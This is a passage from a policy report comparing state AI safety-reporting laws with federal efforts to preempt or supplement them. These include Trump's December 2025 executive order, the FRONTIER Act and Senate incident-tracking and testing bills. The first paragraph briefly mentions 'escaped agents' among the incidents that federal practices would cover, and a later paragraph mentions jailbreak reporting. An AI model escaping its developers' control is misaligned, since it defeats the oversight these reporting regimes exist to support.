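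No existing federal rule fits easily. CIRCIA, once in force, will cover stolen weights more strictly than SB 53 but will not cover a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon. The October practices cover escaped agents broadly but do not cover criminals who misuse a model. Cal OES may designate more than one document, but these two together would still leave gaps. Guidance is eligible for designation, so if a developer opted into a designated voluntary federal practice, California's Attorney General could enforce it against that developer. Unlike New York, California does not require that the state receive a copy of the federal report.

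President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 aimed to displace state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, including any that compel developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

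The order has had little visible effect on the three laws in this comparison. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, New York finished rewriting the RAISE Act in March, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. No court appears to have blocked any of them, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a reporting standard. If it adopted a strict enough standard, Cal OES could designate that standard. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, and called it "absurd" for the federal government to tell states not to regulate AI while doing nothing itself.

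Congress could displace state laws much more effectively. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill against new state duties, could stop California from widening SB 53 even if the present law survived, depending on the bill's final wording. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, also prefers federal regulation, but he wants a new institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually become the national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants Congress to pass mandatory safety standards early in 2027.

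PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) lists a Senate bill dated July 21, 2026 to improve the "tracking and processing" of AI security and safety incidents. The bill has the same stated purpose as the Secure AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill that would have extended the government's vulnerability databases to AI and created a voluntary database of incidents and near misses. A bill like the 2024 one would give researchers somewhere to report a jailbreak but would not require developers to report anything.

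The other is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, where officials might find a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard themselves. Both bills went to the Senate Commerce Committee. They will lapse along with the FRONTIER Act unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.
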